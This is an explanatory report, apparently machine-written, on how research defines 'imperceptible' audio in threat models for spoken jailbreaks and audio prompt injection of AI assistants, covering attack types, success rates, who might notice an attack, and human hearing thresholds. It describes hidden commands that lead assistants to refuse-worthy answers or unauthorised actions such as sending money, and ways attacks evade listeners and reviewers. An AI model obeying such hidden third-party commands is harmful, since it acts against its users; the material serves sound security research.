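# Defining human imperceptibility in threat models for spoken jailbreaks of AI assistants

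## What is a spoken jailbreak, and what is a threat model?

A spoken jailbreak is audio input that gets an AI assistant to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The audio may be a plain spoken request, an altered recording, or a sound that nobody in the room hears. Research on hidden commands for voice assistants goes back to at least 2017. Since then, many assistants have begun to run on large language models, hold long conversations, retain information about their users and operate other software.

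Many papers on these attacks call the hostile sound "imperceptible" or "inaudible" and include that claim in their threat model, the statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they are able and allowed to do. The claim matters because somebody may well stop an attack that works only while a strange voice gives orders out loud, but nobody will try to stop one that works in what seems to be a silent room. Yet researchers use these words for several different conditions, some about whether people can hear the sound and others about whether they notice it.

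### Two designs of assistant

The older design is a chain, or cascade, in which a speech recogniser turns sound into text, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser speaks it. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the text in the middle makes errors easier to locate. However, the chain adds delay, carries mistakes from one stage to the next, and loses intonation and overlapping talk.

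That loss provides some protection. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls the chain "inherently lossy" because accent, emotion and speaking style never reach the language model. Neither does anything else the recogniser leaves out of the transcript, so a hidden sound can steer the language model only by changing the transcript's words, which a developer can inspect. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, recommends the chain to anyone who wants to store the transcript or run policy checks on it before the assistant answers.

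The newer design is the audio-language model, which takes sound as input directly rather than relying only on a transcript. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three parts: an encoder that turns stretches of sound into lists of numbers, a projector that converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model itself, which does the reasoning. Some models instead cut speech into units from a fixed inventory, a kind of alphabet of sounds, and process these alongside text. According to the survey, fixed units may lose acoustic cues that bear on safety, while continuous numbers keep the fine detail of a voice, which leaves more room for manipulation.

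Products mix the two. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, GPT-Live is the model behind ChatGPT Voice. It can listen and speak at the same time, but it hands reasoning and the use of other software to a separate system, which may be a developer's existing text workflow. Because such an assistant processes speech like an audio-language model but does much of its reasoning like a chain, a paper that reports an attack on "voice assistants" has to specify which parts it tested.

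### From the air to the answer

Sound is a rapid fluctuation of air pressure. Its frequency is the number of fluctuations per second, measured in hertz (Hz) or kilohertz (1 kHz is 1,000 Hz), and people hear a higher frequency as a higher pitch. The decibel (dB) expresses a ratio of powers as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 dB means ten times the power and 20 dB means a hundred times. For sound in air, the usual reference is a pressure of 20 micropascals, which is close to the faintest mid-pitched tone that a healthy young listener can detect. Levels relative to this reference are written as dB SPL, for sound pressure level. Ordinary conversation is about 60 dB SPL.

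When someone in a kitchen asks an assistant to set a timer, the microphone picks up their voice mixed with the extractor fan, the radio and echoes off the walls. People in the kitchen hear a different mixture because the sounds travel different distances to their ears.

The microphone turns sound pressure into voltage. Its sensitivity to different frequencies differs from the ear's, and it may respond to vibrations that a listener can't sense. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of attacks at this stage, in which the sensor lets in machine-readable input that is not ordinary speech addressed to the device. A converter then measures the voltage thousands of times a second and stores each measurement as a number. At 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate in speech recognition, the recording can hold frequencies only up to half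 that rate, or 8 kHz, so it loses higher sounds that people can still hear.

Next, the system has to decide whether the speaker has finished and whether the words were meant for the assistant. Earlier systems used a small model called a turn detector to decide whether the speaker had finished. Uberti and Malkani, in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, explain that their model doesn't use one because it keeps listening while it talks. Deciding whether the words were meant for the assistant is harder, because the assistant has to infer things a person would simply know, such as that a voice on the radio isn't talking to it. Wang and colleagues warn that continuous listening leaves the assistant more exposed, since surrounding sound can enter the conversation unless the system tracks where it came from.

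The recogniser or encoder then processes the signal. Its training determines which features affect its output, and these may differ from the ones that matter to a listener. Its output may change because of a difference too small for anyone to detect, yet stay the same despite an obvious one. Finally, the assistant answers or sets the timer. Xu and colleagues call the point where a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or a request ready to run the "commitment boundary". Until then, a mishearing can still be corrected, but only if someone notices that something is wrong.

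### Refusals, jailbreaks and injections

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare a model's answers and then rewards the model for the kind they prefer. Luo and colleagues observe that most audio-language models inherit their safety training from the text model inside them, so it took place before the model received any audio. An assistant that refuses harmless questions also fails its users.

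A jailbreak gets past an AI assistant's refusals. Aloufi and colleagues distinguish two properties that a spoken jailbreak can test. They define safety as handling harmful spoken requests correctly however they sound, and security as behaving stably when someone deliberately tampers with the input. A harmful request in an unusual accent tests safety, while a jailbreak hidden inside a recording tests both properties.

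Audio prompt injection is a different offence. Here a third party places instructions in audio that an assistant processes for someone else, for instance in the soundtrack of a video that a user wants summarised. The instruction may ask for nothing that a model would refuse its own user. What is wrong is the source. Wang and colleagues put this into a short formalism. From a sound x in a context c, the system infers a source ŝ and an intended addressee d̂, and a policy P then decides whether to permit the requested operation u:

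â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

Given the true source and addressee, the same policy would return a\*. A security failure is any case where â = 1 and a\* = 0, meaning that the system permits something it would have forbidden if it had correctly identified who was speaking and to whom. This definition doesn't depend on whether people can hear the command, so an assistant that obeys a stranger shouting through the letterbox has failed as much as one that obeys a sound nobody heard.

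When an attacker alters an existing recording, the perturbation is the difference between the altered version and the original. Papers often report its size as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the original relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels. A higher SNR means a smaller change. The ratio describes the audio file and does not specify how loudly it is played.

Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. With white-box access, they know the model's internals, including the weights learned in training. With black-box access, they can only send in audio and observe the output, as an ordinary customer would. Grey-box access falls in between, for example when attackers can inspect the encoder but not the rest of the model. White-box results are the best evidence of what is possible in principle, but black-box results are more direct evidence about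 a commercial assistant whose maker keeps the internals private.

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker intended, as the study defines it. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as

success rate = (1/n) Σ E(x̃ᵢ, M(x̃ᵢ))

where x̃ᵢ is the i-th of n harmful requests after the attack has changed it, M is the model, and E is a judge that returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise. The judge in their experiments was itself a language model, which they checked against human annotators. The counting rule deserves as much attention as the formula. For two of their five attacks they made up to twenty versions of each request and recorded a success if any version got through, which is a far more generous test than a single try.

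### A wide family, of which a part is hidden

Three surveys from 2026 classify these attacks differently. Feng and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the layer they act on: the words, the manner of speaking, the waveform, or the model's internal representations. Luo and colleagues use five classes, with separate ones for switching language or accent and for triggers that an attacker plants during training. Wang and colleagues cover the widest range. Their twenty-row table of attacks on audio-driven agents includes voice impersonation, poisoning an assistant's long-term memory, and requests designed to exhaust a device's computing power.

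Only a small part of this range of attacks concerns what people fail to hear. One of the twenty rows covers covert injection, meaning commands that arrive outside ordinary audible speech. Another covers waveform manipulation, where some attacks aim at stealth and others do not. Feng and colleagues use "imperceptible" only for certain perturbations in the waveform layer, which also includes echo, pitch changes and background music, all of which a listener would normally hear. Attacks that work through the words or the manner of speaking are ordinary speech that anyone in earshot can follow.

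Spoken jailbreaks often work even when a listener could hear them. Feng and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on ten openly available models. When a synthetic voice simply spoke the request, the success rate was 7.1%. The best rewording attack reached 37.6%, and an attack that varied the manner of speaking reached 45.8% under the twenty-version rule. All five attacks were audible, so the figures don't show how hidden attacks compare with audible ones. They do suggest that an attacker has little reason to hide an attack when there is nobody to hide it from. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure stealth, and they ask future benchmarks to report it.

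The surveys also use "imperceptible" loosely. Luo and colleagues write in one sentence of imperceptible perturbations and natural background noise that steer a model without altering the meaning people perceive. But preserving the meaning doesn't make a sound imperceptible, since people can hear a loud hiss over a sentence and still understand the sentence.

### The parts of a threat model

Two 2026 papers show how researchers specify a threat model. *Sirens' Whisper* covers jailbreaks that reach the assistant through the air, and *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* covers altered recordings that make speech systems misrecognize words.

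| Part of the threat model | *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) | *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker wants | Answers that the model should refuse | Wrong transcriptions |
| What the attacker knows | Nothing of the target's internals; everything about a substitute model | Nothing of the target's internals; full access to substitute encoders |
| What the attacker can do | Play sound in the victim's surroundings | Alter a speech recording in advance |
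| What people may perceive | The sound is inaudible and does not alert nearby users | The noise "remains acceptable" |

The first three rows could apply to almost any branch of computer security. The last row is specific to attacks on machine perception, and it needs a justification because the formal definition of a security failure does not include it.

There are two reasons to limit how noticeable a perturbation can be. First, Wang and colleagues describe an adversarial recording as audio altered so that the machine's processing departs from the harmless content, which presupposes that a person can still hear that content. Without any limit, an attacker could replace the recording with a new spoken request. The model would then interpret the audio correctly, and a high success rate would not be evidence of a gap between human and machine hearing. Second, people who hear something odd can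 interrupt the assistant, cancel the action or unplug the device. Feng and colleagues therefore count detectability against an attack, along with computing time and the number of queries.

Neither reason determines how strict the limit should be, and it could require any of four conditions. A sound is inaudible if a given listener cannot detect it under given conditions. It is unnoticed if an attentive listener could detect it but someone not listening for it does not register it, such as a murmur under the noise of a kitchen fan. It is unintelligible if people hear it but cannot make out the words. It is unsuspicious if they hear it but take it for something harmless, such as noise, echo or music. Inaudibility is a matter of hearing, while the other three conditions depend on attention, language and expectation, which vary from person to person and moment to moment.

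Papers switch between these conditions, though *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) explicitly sorts its attacks into sounds that are inaudible, sounds that are audible but hard to make out, and sounds that are audible but confusing in meaning. People would hear the second and third kinds, so any concealment they offer does not depend on silence. The threat model in *Sirens' Whisper* requires that the sound be inaudible and that it not alert users. The first requirement is much stronger, because a sound that nobody can detect cannot alert anyone, but many audible sounds also go unnoticed or raise no alarm. The paper does specify that the perception of nearby users is what counts. The threat model in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* requires acceptable noise but does not specify to whom it must be acceptable.

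## Who must fail to notice the attack?

Whether a sound is imperceptible depends on who is listening, so a threat model that requires imperceptibility must specify the listener. Many published spoken jailbreaks involve no listener from whom the attack must be hidden.

### Users who attack their own assistant

Suppose someone wants their own assistant to explain something that its safety training makes it refuse to discuss. They choose the audio, play or upload it, and read the answer. No other listener has to be deceived, so this attacker has no reason to make the attack harder by requiring the audio to sound innocent.

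Most research on spoken jailbreaks has had this person in mind. *AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared seven earlier attacks on audio-language models and found that all assumed the attacker fully controls what the user says. It accepts that stealth "may be negligible" in that case. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a jailbreak's output typically reaches only the person who asked for it, which is one reason people argue about how much harm jailbreaks do.

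More fundamentally, a limit on the input makes little sense for jailbreaks. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares them with the older problem of fooling image classifiers. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct, so researchers limited how much the altered picture could differ from the original. But a harmful answer is harmful whatever the user typed or said to get it. Rando and colleagues therefore conclude that jailbreaks have no meaningful bound of this kind. They write about text, but the reasoning also applies to speech.

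These users may still want to get past the provider. Chen and colleagues report that their ways of disguising speech also helped it past automated moderation, but audio that no filter catches may be perfectly clear to a person. If a paper on this kind of attack reports that its perturbations are imperceptible, the finding may be good evidence of how fragile the model's refusals are, but imperceptibility doesn't make the attack more dangerous.

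### Users who have to be fooled

A third-party attacker, unlike an attacker who is the user, must stay hidden from the user. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction. The third party has two routes, which put the victim in rather different positions.

On the first route, the attacker plays sound near the victim. Sadasivan and colleagues imagine background noise in a public place that makes a stranger's assistant delete calendar entries or send money, though they acknowledge that their test left out safeguards such as password checks on payments. *AudioJailbreak* adds homes, meeting rooms and information kiosks, and assumes the attacker doesn't know in advance what the user will say. The victim hears the sound once, mixed with other sounds. Someone waiting for the answer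 to a question they have just asked will probably be listening to the device, unlike someone at the sink with their back to it.

On the second route, the attacker alters a recording and gets the victim to submit it. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh et al., 2023) describes clips that arrive by email or message, or sit on a web page, until a user asks a chatbot about them. The victim can replay the clip as often as they like, but may never play it at all, since people often ask for a summary to avoid listening. Papers usually measure a perturbation against the unaltered recording, which the victim seldom has. Without knowing the original, the victim can only judge whether the clip sounds right for what it is supposed to be, though they may know the original if it is a familiar song or their own meeting.

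Hiding the sound doesn't necessarily hide the attack, because the assistant's reply can reveal it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of their perturbations and did not aim for stealth. In one of their two attacks, the chatbot stated the attacker's instruction in its first answer, visible to the user, and they concede that this was not stealthy. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had raised the same problem for home voice assistants. They had to assume that the device gives no spoken confirmation and that a person is present whose suspicions matter for a hidden command to be worth worrying about. If the attacker doesn't mind the device announcing that it has unlocked the door, there is arguably no reason to disguise the command.

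A slow reply could also alert the user. Chen and colleagues argue in *AudioJailbreak* that the total delay would usually stay under the two seconds or so that users tolerate, and that people tend to blame longer waits on technical trouble.

### Other people who may listen

Bystanders, staff who review recordings and defenders with measuring tools may all encounter the same attack, under very different conditions.

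| Listener | What they hear | When | How attentively | Replay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User attacking their own assistant | Everything, having chosen it | Before and during the attack | Fully | Yes |
| User with an attacker nearby | Sound in the room, mixed with other noise | Once, as it happens | Anything from waiting for a reply to ignoring the device | No |
| User who submits a recording | The file, if they play it | Before or after submitting it | Varies | Yes |
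| Bystander | Sound in the room, from another spot | Once, as it happens | Barely | No |
| Reviewer of logs | What the microphone captured, if the provider kept it | Hours or days later | Closely, if a complaint prompted the review | Yes |
| Defender with instruments | The recording, plus measurements and displays of it | During or after the attack | Closely, or by automatic check | Yes, and can slow it down |

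An attack is easiest to hide from a single bystander, who doesn't know what the assistant's owner asked for, and harder to hide from a crowd. If each of twenty bystanders independently has a 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People in one room share the same noise and distractions, so their chances of noticing aren't independent, but someone in a railway station may still be likely to notice an attack that one person would usually miss.

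Reviewers hear what the microphone captured, which may include an odd noise that no one present could have reported. If the provider stores only a transcript, they have nothing to listen to. The closest evidence on such reviewers comes from banking. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) considers fraud investigators who check a voice login after a customer reports strange activity on an account. Such an investigator would notice a song playing where a caller should be speaking.

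A defender with instruments may be able to detect an attack without hearing it. Tampering that is hard to hear can still be visible in a spectrogram, which shows how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time. Travers and colleagues spotted traces of one published attack in the display of an ordinary audio editor, a check they say needs no special skill. They also propose three simple checks on the stages between the microphone and the model, and tried two of them. Security researchers already expect a defence to hold against attackers who adapt to it, and Travers and colleagues ask that anyone who calls an attack stealthy also test it against defenders who adapt.

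### Four standards

Which of these people an attack gets past depends on which of the four conditions it meets.

A dog whistle pitched above its owner's hearing is *inaudible* to the owner. If an attack uses a sound that is inaudible to the user, neither the user nor any bystander whose hearing is no better can hear it, however hard they listen. A child in the same room may hear it, and an instrument that covers the right frequencies will detect it.

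People don't notice a refrigerator's hum until it stops. An attack that is just as easy to ignore will go unnoticed by people who are busy with something else, including most bystanders and many users. It will be noticed by anyone with a reason to listen for it, such as a reviewer who has headphones and can replay the recording.

An attack is *unintelligible* if people can hear it but can't make out the words, like a station announcement over a bad loudspeaker. Such an attack can get past a user who would step in only if they understood the command, but not one who would ask what the noise was. Gilmer and colleagues note that early work on hidden voice commands used this standard, with a human third party as the listener. How often people notice and understand such speech has to be measured, and this report covers that later with the evidence on safety training. Unintelligibility protects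 the attacker less when a reviewer can replay the audio, because the reviewer gets several tries at making out the words.

A sound is *unsuspicious* if people hear it but don't suspect anything, as with a jingle in a television advertisement. An attack that uses such a sound can get past an attentive user, and also past a reviewer if nobody has complained. This property depends on the setting more than the other three do, because a sound that is normal in a living room may be very strange on a bank's telephone line.

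An inaudible sound also meets the other three standards, but those three can't be ranked by strictness. Listeners may understand every word of a cheerful advertisement without becoming suspicious, yet notice a burst of gabble they can't understand. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious people would find a near-copy of a clean recording than a short unintelligible noise, and say only that it depends on where the device is.

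*AudioJailbreak* chooses its standard deliberately, defining stealth as hiding the audio's malicious intent. The victim may hear the sound as long as they don't grasp its purpose. The paper rejects a limit on perturbation size as insufficient, since listeners can still understand a harmful request when the perturbation added to it is faint. It similarly criticizes an earlier attack that added a sound resembling environmental noise after a harmful spoken instruction, because the instruction itself was not disguised.

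### Is it enough to sound plausible?

Travers and colleagues go further than asking for clearer terms: they think imperceptibility is the wrong goal and call the field's focus on it a "red herring". They studied systems that identify speakers by voice, like those some banks use, but their argument is about people and altered audio in general.

One paper argues that nobody can verify imperceptibility. It defines an imperceptible sample as one that human perception cannot distinguish, across a variety of listening conditions, from the harmless recording behind it. Verifying this would require tests across differences in listeners' training and hearing sensitivity, equipment, volume and background noise. Even with fixed equipment, the researchers' own ability to hear the perturbations changed with the volume and with how hard they were concentrating.

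An attacker doesn't need a sample to be imperceptible, only plausible. A sample counts as plausible if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs for a particular application think it could have come through a natural channel, such as a noisy telephone line. Plausible samples include all imperceptible ones and many that are audibly altered.

The first claim is right about imperceptibility in general but too strong about anything narrower. An experiment can't cover every listener and every room, but it can cover stated listeners in stated conditions, which is all that "inaudible" means when a paper defines it properly. The second claim is harder to dispute, because victims who don't have the original audio can't compare the two versions, so they judge by whether what they hear sounds normal.

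To test plausibility, the team ran a listening study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants first heard six training clips (two genuine, two crudely altered and two from a standard attack) with the expected rating for each. They then rated 30 more clips as normal, abnormal or unsure, all in the same random order. The team rejected submissions from anyone who called one of three pure control tones normal, admitted to answering at random or could not hear the clips, which left 119 of the 150 submissions.

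| Type of clip | Share of ratings that were "abnormal" |
|---|---|
| Speech with obvious tones inserted | 94.4% |
| Command hidden in a song | 93.7% |
| Large perturbation, attack adapted from image research | 75.6% |
| Large perturbation, the team's own attack | 61.8% |
| Genuine speech, noisy | 46.2% |
| Genuine speech, chosen at random | 30.0% |

The most telling result is that listeners trained on only six clips called nearly half of the noisy genuine speech abnormal. Bank staff who did the same would turn away many honest customers, so in practice they would have to tolerate some noise, and an attacker can hide within whatever they tolerate. At the larger perturbation size, the team's own attack did not hide this way, as listeners flagged it about 15 percentage points more often than noisy genuine speech. The standard attack did, and listeners rated it normal five points more often than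 the noisy genuine clips. At the smaller size, listeners rated both attacks normal almost as often as clean genuine speech, within 4.75 points.

These margins are not precise enough to justify the decimals, because each kind of genuine speech was represented by only two clips. A different pair of noisy recordings could have changed the 46% considerably. The team also followed earlier researchers in choosing fairly clean recordings to attack, which favors the attacks in any comparison with noisy or random speech. The fair comparison is with clean speech, and the small perturbations still did well there. Travers and colleagues accept that an online study with uncontrolled headphones could not support a claim of imperceptibility, but they call those uncontrolled factors irrelevant to plausibility. That seems too quick, because a hiss that can't be heard through a laptop speaker may make the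 same clip sound abnormal through good headphones.

The result for the song doesn't transfer to home assistants, because any song is abnormal on a bank's voice login but music is ordinary in a kitchen. A listener who would catch the attack on a phone line might well not suspect it at home. Earlier researchers had hidden commands in music and reported that listeners did not recognise the commands. According to Travers and colleagues, however, more than 90% of people surveyed about one such attack heard speech in it, and more than 60% heard noise in a later version.

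### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

Gilmer and colleagues had made a broader version of this objection three years earlier. They reviewed research on defending classifiers, mostly of images, against slightly altered inputs. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Many of the papers presented this as a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need a change that no person could detect, and could not find a compelling example.

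Their examples show why. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. People who stream a pirated boxing match can crop the picture, because their viewers are on their side and will tolerate it. Some attackers don't need to change anything and can keep trying ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake. The equivalent spoken jailbreak is a harmful request made in a plain voice, which sometimes works.

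Gilmer and colleagues propose a range of rules in place of the single one. The strictest requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Looser rules require it only to preserve the content, look like a real input of some kind, or carry a particular payload. Under the loosest, any input is allowed. They put the home voice assistant in the middle of the range, because the audio only has to avoid suspicion, and move it to the loosest end if nobody is listening. They also observe that whether people can distinguish two inputs depends on how long they have and whether they are motivated to look for differences.

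The case they could not find in 2018 may be somewhat easier to construct now, since assistants that operate other software can act without saying so. Even then, the attacker must avoid making the victim suspicious, and either an inaudible sound or an audible jingle would achieve that.

The usual reply is that a limit can be useful without being realistic. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that small-change limits are "highly limited" as descriptions of real threats. Their defence of them starts from the form such a limit takes,

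D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original input, x′ the altered one, D a measure of the difference between them and ε the largest difference allowed. Once D and ε are fixed, a claim that a defence works can be proved wrong, and two defences tested under the same limit can be compared. Without a stated threat model, they argue, such a claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

They also argue that a defence that fails against attackers limited to small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, who can make those changes too. A defence that withstands small changes may still fail against other attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard benchmark for comparing defences, therefore treats resistance to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. The two camps are not far apart, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2018 objection and the 2019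 reply. The 2018 paper grants that numerical rules made follow-up research easier. It also reports that the best solutions to the small-change problem did not seem to carry over to other threats, and that later researchers showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported.

For audio, the reply holds up only in part. It justifies a limit that researchers can calculate or measure, and the word "imperceptible" alone doesn't specify one. It also needs an original recording to measure from, which exists when an attacker alters a clip but not when they play a new sound into a room. And the argument from failure assumes that the real attacker can do everything the limited one can. An attacker who edits a file controls every value in it, but echoes and distance alter sound played through a loudspeaker. *AudioJailbreak* reports that earlier attacks were significantly less successful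 when played over the air, so a defence that fails on files may still work in a room.

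## How quiet must a sound be to go unheard?

Inaudibility is the only one of the four conditions that researchers can tie to a physical level. They start from the absolute threshold, the lowest level at which a listener detects a sound in quiet. This threshold depends heavily on frequency.

The International Organization for Standardization's *Acoustics — Normal equal-loudness-level contours* (2023), known as ISO 226, gives reference hearing thresholds for pure tones, which are sounds of a single frequency. The threshold is 26.5 dB SPL at 100 Hz, a low hum. It falls to 2.4 dB at 1 kHz and −5.4 dB at 4 kHz, a piercing whistle. (A negative level means that the sound's pressure is below the 20-micropascal reference.) A typical listener needs about 32 dB more, or roughly 1,500 times as much power, to detect the hum than to detect the whistle.

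Much of this unevenness arises before sound reaches the inner ear. According to *Psychoacoustics*, a handbook chapter on hearing, the inner ear is about equally sensitive to all but the lowest and highest frequencies. But the outer ear and ear canal resonate, which raises the level at the eardrum by as much as 15 dB around 3 kHz.

ISO 389-7, *Acoustics — Reference zero for the calibration of audiometric equipment* (2019), a companion standard for calibrating hearing tests, gives the same thresholds and continues up to 18 kHz. The 2019 revision recalculated thresholds only at 20 Hz and 18 kHz. In *Revision of ISO 226 "Normal Equal-Loudness-Level Contours" from 2003 to 2023 edition*, Suzuki, Takeshima and Kurakata (2024) report that ISO 226 changed by at most 0.6 dB, so papers that relied on the older edition don't need correcting.

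### Terhardt's formula

Engineers who need a threshold at any frequency, not just the tabulated ones, can use an approximation:

T(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 e^(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴

Here T is the threshold in dB SPL and f is the frequency in kilohertz. The first term shrinks as f rises, which reflects the ear's weak response to deep sounds. The second term subtracts up to 6.5 dB around 3.3 kHz, near the ear's resonance, and the 0.6 sets how narrow that dip is. The third term is negligible at low frequencies but grows sixteenfold each time the frequency doubles, so it dominates at the top of the range.

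The formula's usual source is Terhardt's *Calculating virtual pitch* (1979), whose main subject is how to extract the pitch of speech and music automatically. Beauchamp (2014), in *Terhardt article*, a message to a mailing list on hearing, quoted the formula from a textbook and asked whether anyone had checked it. Comparing it with the ISO values is straightforward:

| Frequency | Formula (dB SPL) | ISO threshold (dB SPL) |
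|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 23.0 | 26.5 |
| 1 kHz | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 kHz | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| 8 kHz | 4.8 | 12.6 |
| 12.5 kHz | 24.9 | 12.3 |

Up to 4 kHz, the formula and the ISO threshold agree to within 4 dB. At 12.5 kHz, the formula is almost 13 dB too high, so a sound below the threshold it gives may still be audible. For example, a tone at that frequency and 20 dB SPL would count as inaudible under the formula, although it is nearly 8 dB above the ISO threshold.

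### Loudness is not level

Level is a physical quantity, while loudness is how strong a sound seems to a listener. To compare loudness, researchers ask people to match each sound to a 1 kHz tone. The level of the matching tone in dB SPL is the sound's loudness level in phons. An equal-loudness contour joins the combinations of frequency and level that have the same number of phons. By the formula in ISO 226, a tone on the 40-phon contour needs about 64 dB SPL at 100 Hz but only 37 dB at 4 kHz.

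Phons only rank sounds by loudness, while sones express how many times louder one seems than another. A 1 kHz tone at 40 dB SPL has a loudness of 1 sone, and a sound of 2 sones seems twice as loud. Above about 40 dB SPL, loudness doubles with every 10 dB increase. Below that, *Psychoacoustics* explains, loudness changes faster with level, so a small turn of the volume control makes more difference to a very faint sound than to a conversation.

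Sound-level meters often give a single figure in dBA, meaning decibels with A-weighting. *Entropy-based Tuning of Musical Instruments* (2012) describes this weighting, defined in the international standard IEC 61672, as the most common choice below 55 dB. It reduces the frequencies the ear is less sensitive to before the meter adds up all the frequencies, taking about 19 dB off a 100 Hz tone and adding about 1 dB at 4 kHz. The resulting figure is a poor test of audibility, though it is useful for comparing noisy streets. A reading of 5 dBA could come from a 100 Hz tone at 24 dB SPL, just below the threshold of hearing at that frequency, or from a 4 kHz tone at 4 dB SPL, 9 dB above the threshold there.

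The detection threshold also depends on how long a tone lasts. Beyond about half a second, a longer tone is no easier to detect. Below about 200 milliseconds, the threshold rises by roughly 3 dB each time the duration halves, so a 25-millisecond tone must be about 9 dB more intense than a 200-millisecond tone to be heard.

All these figures describe pure tones, but few perturbations are pure tones. ISO 226 may also apply to narrow bands of noise, but ISO cautions that it is less valid for broad bands and refers readers to other standards for the loudness of arbitrary sounds. The ear combines energy from different frequencies. *The Human Auditory System and Audio* (2023) notes that people can hear a complex tone even when each of its component frequencies is below its own threshold. A paper that shows only that every component of a perturbation's spectrum is below the threshold curve has therefore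 not shown that the perturbation is inaudible.

### A file has no loudness

The sound level that reaches a listener depends on the volume control, the amplifier, the loudspeaker and the listener's distance from it. In the open, each doubling of that distance lowers the level by about 6 dB. The level therefore can't be calculated from the numbers in a digital recording alone, which audio software commonly scales to lie between −1 and 1.

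Designers of compressed audio formats such as MP3 want the distortion from compression to stay below what listeners can hear, but they don't know how loudly anyone will play the file. According to Painter and Spanias (2000), in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, they usually assume a volume setting at which the smallest possible signal plays at about 0 dB SPL. In a 16-bit file the largest value is about 33,000 times the smallest step, a ratio of 90 dB, so the loudest possible sound would play at about 90 dB SPL. Painter and Spanias call this assumption conservative for quiet to moderate listening. A listener who turns the volume higher may hear the distortion.

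The sound level of a perturbation depends on the playback volume. If a perturbation contains a steady component 50 dB below the peaks of the recording, that component plays at 20 dB SPL when the peaks play at 70 dB SPL. If someone turns the volume up until the peaks reach 90 dB SPL, the component plays at 40 dB SPL.

| Component | Peaks play at | Component plays at | Threshold | In quiet, the component is |
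|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 70 dB SPL | 20 dB SPL | 26.5 dB SPL | 6.5 dB below threshold |
| 100 Hz | 90 dB SPL | 40 dB SPL | 26.5 dB SPL | 13.5 dB above threshold |
| 4 kHz | 70 dB SPL | 20 dB SPL | −5.4 dB SPL | 25.4 dB above threshold |
| 4 kHz | 90 dB SPL | 40 dB SPL | −5.4 dB SPL | 45.4 dB above threshold |

At the lower volume, a typical listener would hear the 4 kHz component but not the 100 Hz one. At the higher volume they would hear both, with loudness levels of about 43 phons at 4 kHz and 11 phons at 100 Hz by the ISO 226 formula. The 11-phon figure is rough because there are few measurements of such faint sounds. The 4 kHz component would fall below the threshold only if the peaks played below about 45 dB SPL, barely louder than a whisper, which *Music in Terms of Science* (2012) puts at 40 dB.

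The ratio between the component and the peaks is 50 dB in every row. Many papers report only a ratio of this kind, the signal-to-noise ratio, so readers can't tell which row applies. The table also assumes a loudspeaker that reproduces both frequencies equally well, which small ones don't, and leaves out the rest of the recording, which may mask the component while it plays.

### Half the time, for half the listeners

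The chance that a listener detects a sound rises gradually with the sound's level, and the graph of that chance against level is called the psychometric curve. The threshold is a point that researchers choose on this curve. The 2005 edition of ISO 389-7 defines it as the level at which a person correctly detects the sound in 50% of repeated trials. *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task* also treats 50% as standard when people simply report whether they heard anything.

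Other experiments present two intervals and ask which one contained the sound. Listeners who hear nothing still guess correctly half the time, so researchers often set the threshold at 75%. This is similar to the first convention, because someone who hears the sound on half the trials and guesses on the rest will get 50% right by hearing and another 25% by guessing. But ISO warns that a different test procedure can shift thresholds by several decibels on average.

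The chance of detecting a sound falls gradually as its level drops, so someone may still hear a sound that is 1 or 2 dB below their threshold. The curve relating detection to level is steepest around its 50% point, as *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase* notes, so small changes in level matter most there. Borst and Goedegebure (2025), in *Tonal Tinnitus Does Not Interfere with Tone Detection*, measured this curve in 36 adults, half of whom had tinnitus. They played six-second tones through headphones in a soundproof room, at each person's estimated threshold and at 2, 4 and 8 dB above and below it. The curve was about as steep in participants with tinnitus as in those without.

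The ISO values are also medians for people aged 18 to 25 with no ear disease, no obstructing wax, no undue exposure to noise or to drugs that damage hearing, and no family history of hearing loss. Half of this group can hear sounds below the published threshold.

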